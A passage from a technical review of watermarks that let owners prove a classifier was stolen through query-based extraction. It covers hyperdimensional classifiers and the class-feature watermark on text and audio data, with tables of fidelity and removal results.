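These thresholds are unusually trustworthy because each trigger has its own random label. With ten classes, an innocent model should match one label in ten, even if it puts every strange input in the same class. The researchers checked this in 36,000 tests per dataset with unrelated trigger sets. For handwritten digits, 0.925% of the tests wrongly indicated ownership, compared with a predicted 0.935%.

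The copies lose the watermark for the reason given earlier. Training builds their prototypes from the vectors of the thief's queries. The triggers' vectors are nearly orthogonal to all of these, so training does little to make the copies give the assigned answers.

Near-orthogonality helps the owner if the thief steals the file instead. The stolen AdaptHD and OnlineHD originals still averaged between 42.3 and 50 matches after the researchers trained them further on the same fifth of the data, this time with correct labels. Corrections based on ordinary inputs hardly affected the answers to the triggers. This watermark therefore usefully protects a classifier on a device that someone might take apart, but gives no protection against a thief who queries the classifier and trains a new one.

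### Text and audio

Xiao and colleagues tested their class-feature watermark (CFW) on DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia texts in 14 classes, and on Speech Commands, a collection of single-word recordings in 12 classes. For DBPedia, a language model wrote 300 triggers that imitated the style of the collection but covered unrelated subjects. For Speech Commands, the triggers were 300 recordings from four groups of words that the classifier normally labels "unknown".

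The simulated thief had 5% of the ordinary training data. For the remaining queries, it used news articles to copy the text classifier and recordings of other words to copy the audio classifier. The budgets were 50,000 and 100,000 queries. In the table, the watermark scores count both the assigned label and a second one. Removal refers to the WRK attack.

| Dataset | Theft | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Score before removal | Score after removal | Unmarked models |
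|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | MExMI | 98.03% | 95.15% | 96.62% | 97.33% | 88.72% | 15.39% |
| DBPedia | ActiveThief | 98.03% | 91.35% | 92.82% | 94.32% | 80.64% | 15.39% |
| Speech Commands | MExMI | 97.02% | 96.46% | 97.82% | 95.00% | 82.12% | 8.66% |
| Speech Commands | ActiveThief | 97.02% | 96.33% | 97.73% | 94.00% | 79.35% | 8.66% |

Embedding the watermark lowered accuracy by only 0.14 points on DBPedia and 0.34 on Speech Commands. WRK lowered the copies' watermark scores by 9 to 15 points, similar to the 10 to 17 points on images. Even the lowest score after removal is far above the rate for unmarked models, so an owner could easily prove theft. The copies lost little accuracy from WRK, at most 1.72 points, for the Speech Commands copy made with ActiveThief.

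A removal method designed for text might work better than WRK on the text classifier. WRK makes large numerical changes to ordinary inputs, which suits pixels and sound but not words, so a thief would have to apply it to the numbers that represent the words inside the classifier.

### Data, watermark or queries?

Speech Commands offers the most direct comparison, because researchers have tested three kinds of watermark on it. Jia and colleagues found that copies kept 3.55% of an ordinary watermark and 41.65% of EWE, after subtracting the baseline. Subtracting the baseline from CFW's scores leaves about 85 or 86%. CFW also scored well above the rates Jia and colleagues found for the other two watermarks on CIFAR-10. The two groups used different networks and queries, and CFW's scores count a second label. Even so, the choice of watermark seems to matter much more than whether the classifier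 handles images or sound.

The hyperdimensional study also supports this. It used the same kind of watermark on pictures, speech and sensor readings, and no copy kept it. Changing from an ordinary neural network to a hyperdimensional classifier made no difference either.

The thief's queries probably explain why the text classifier lost more accuracy in the theft than the audio classifier did. The text thief sent news articles, which differ considerably from the encyclopedia entries the classifier was trained on. The audio thief sent twice as many queries, using recordings from a later version of the collection that classifier was trained on. Repeating the text theft with other encyclopedia entries would show how much of the gap comes from the queries.

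The kind of data seems to affect how many queries a thief needs. A few hundred queries were enough for a small citation network, partly because its papers already come with informative features and links. The experiments on image classifiers typically used tens of thousands.

Several important combinations are missing. Zhao and colleagues did not test CFW or T2S (the watermark that relies on a simulated theft) on graph classifiers. Their joint test ends once the thief has a copy, before any attempt at removal. Mei and colleagues tested T2S only on images. On text and audio, Xiao and colleagues tested WRK only against CFW.

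The hyperdimensional study didn't test soft labels or watermarks designed to survive theft. Three of those designs, EWE, CFW and ComMark, would need changes because they train a network to give triggers and ordinary inputs similar internal features, and a hyperdimensional classifier's features are fixed. The owner could instead choose triggers that already overlap with ordinary inputs, such as marked pictures. The copy might then inherit the watermark, but someone who stole the file could also erase the watermark more easily by further training.
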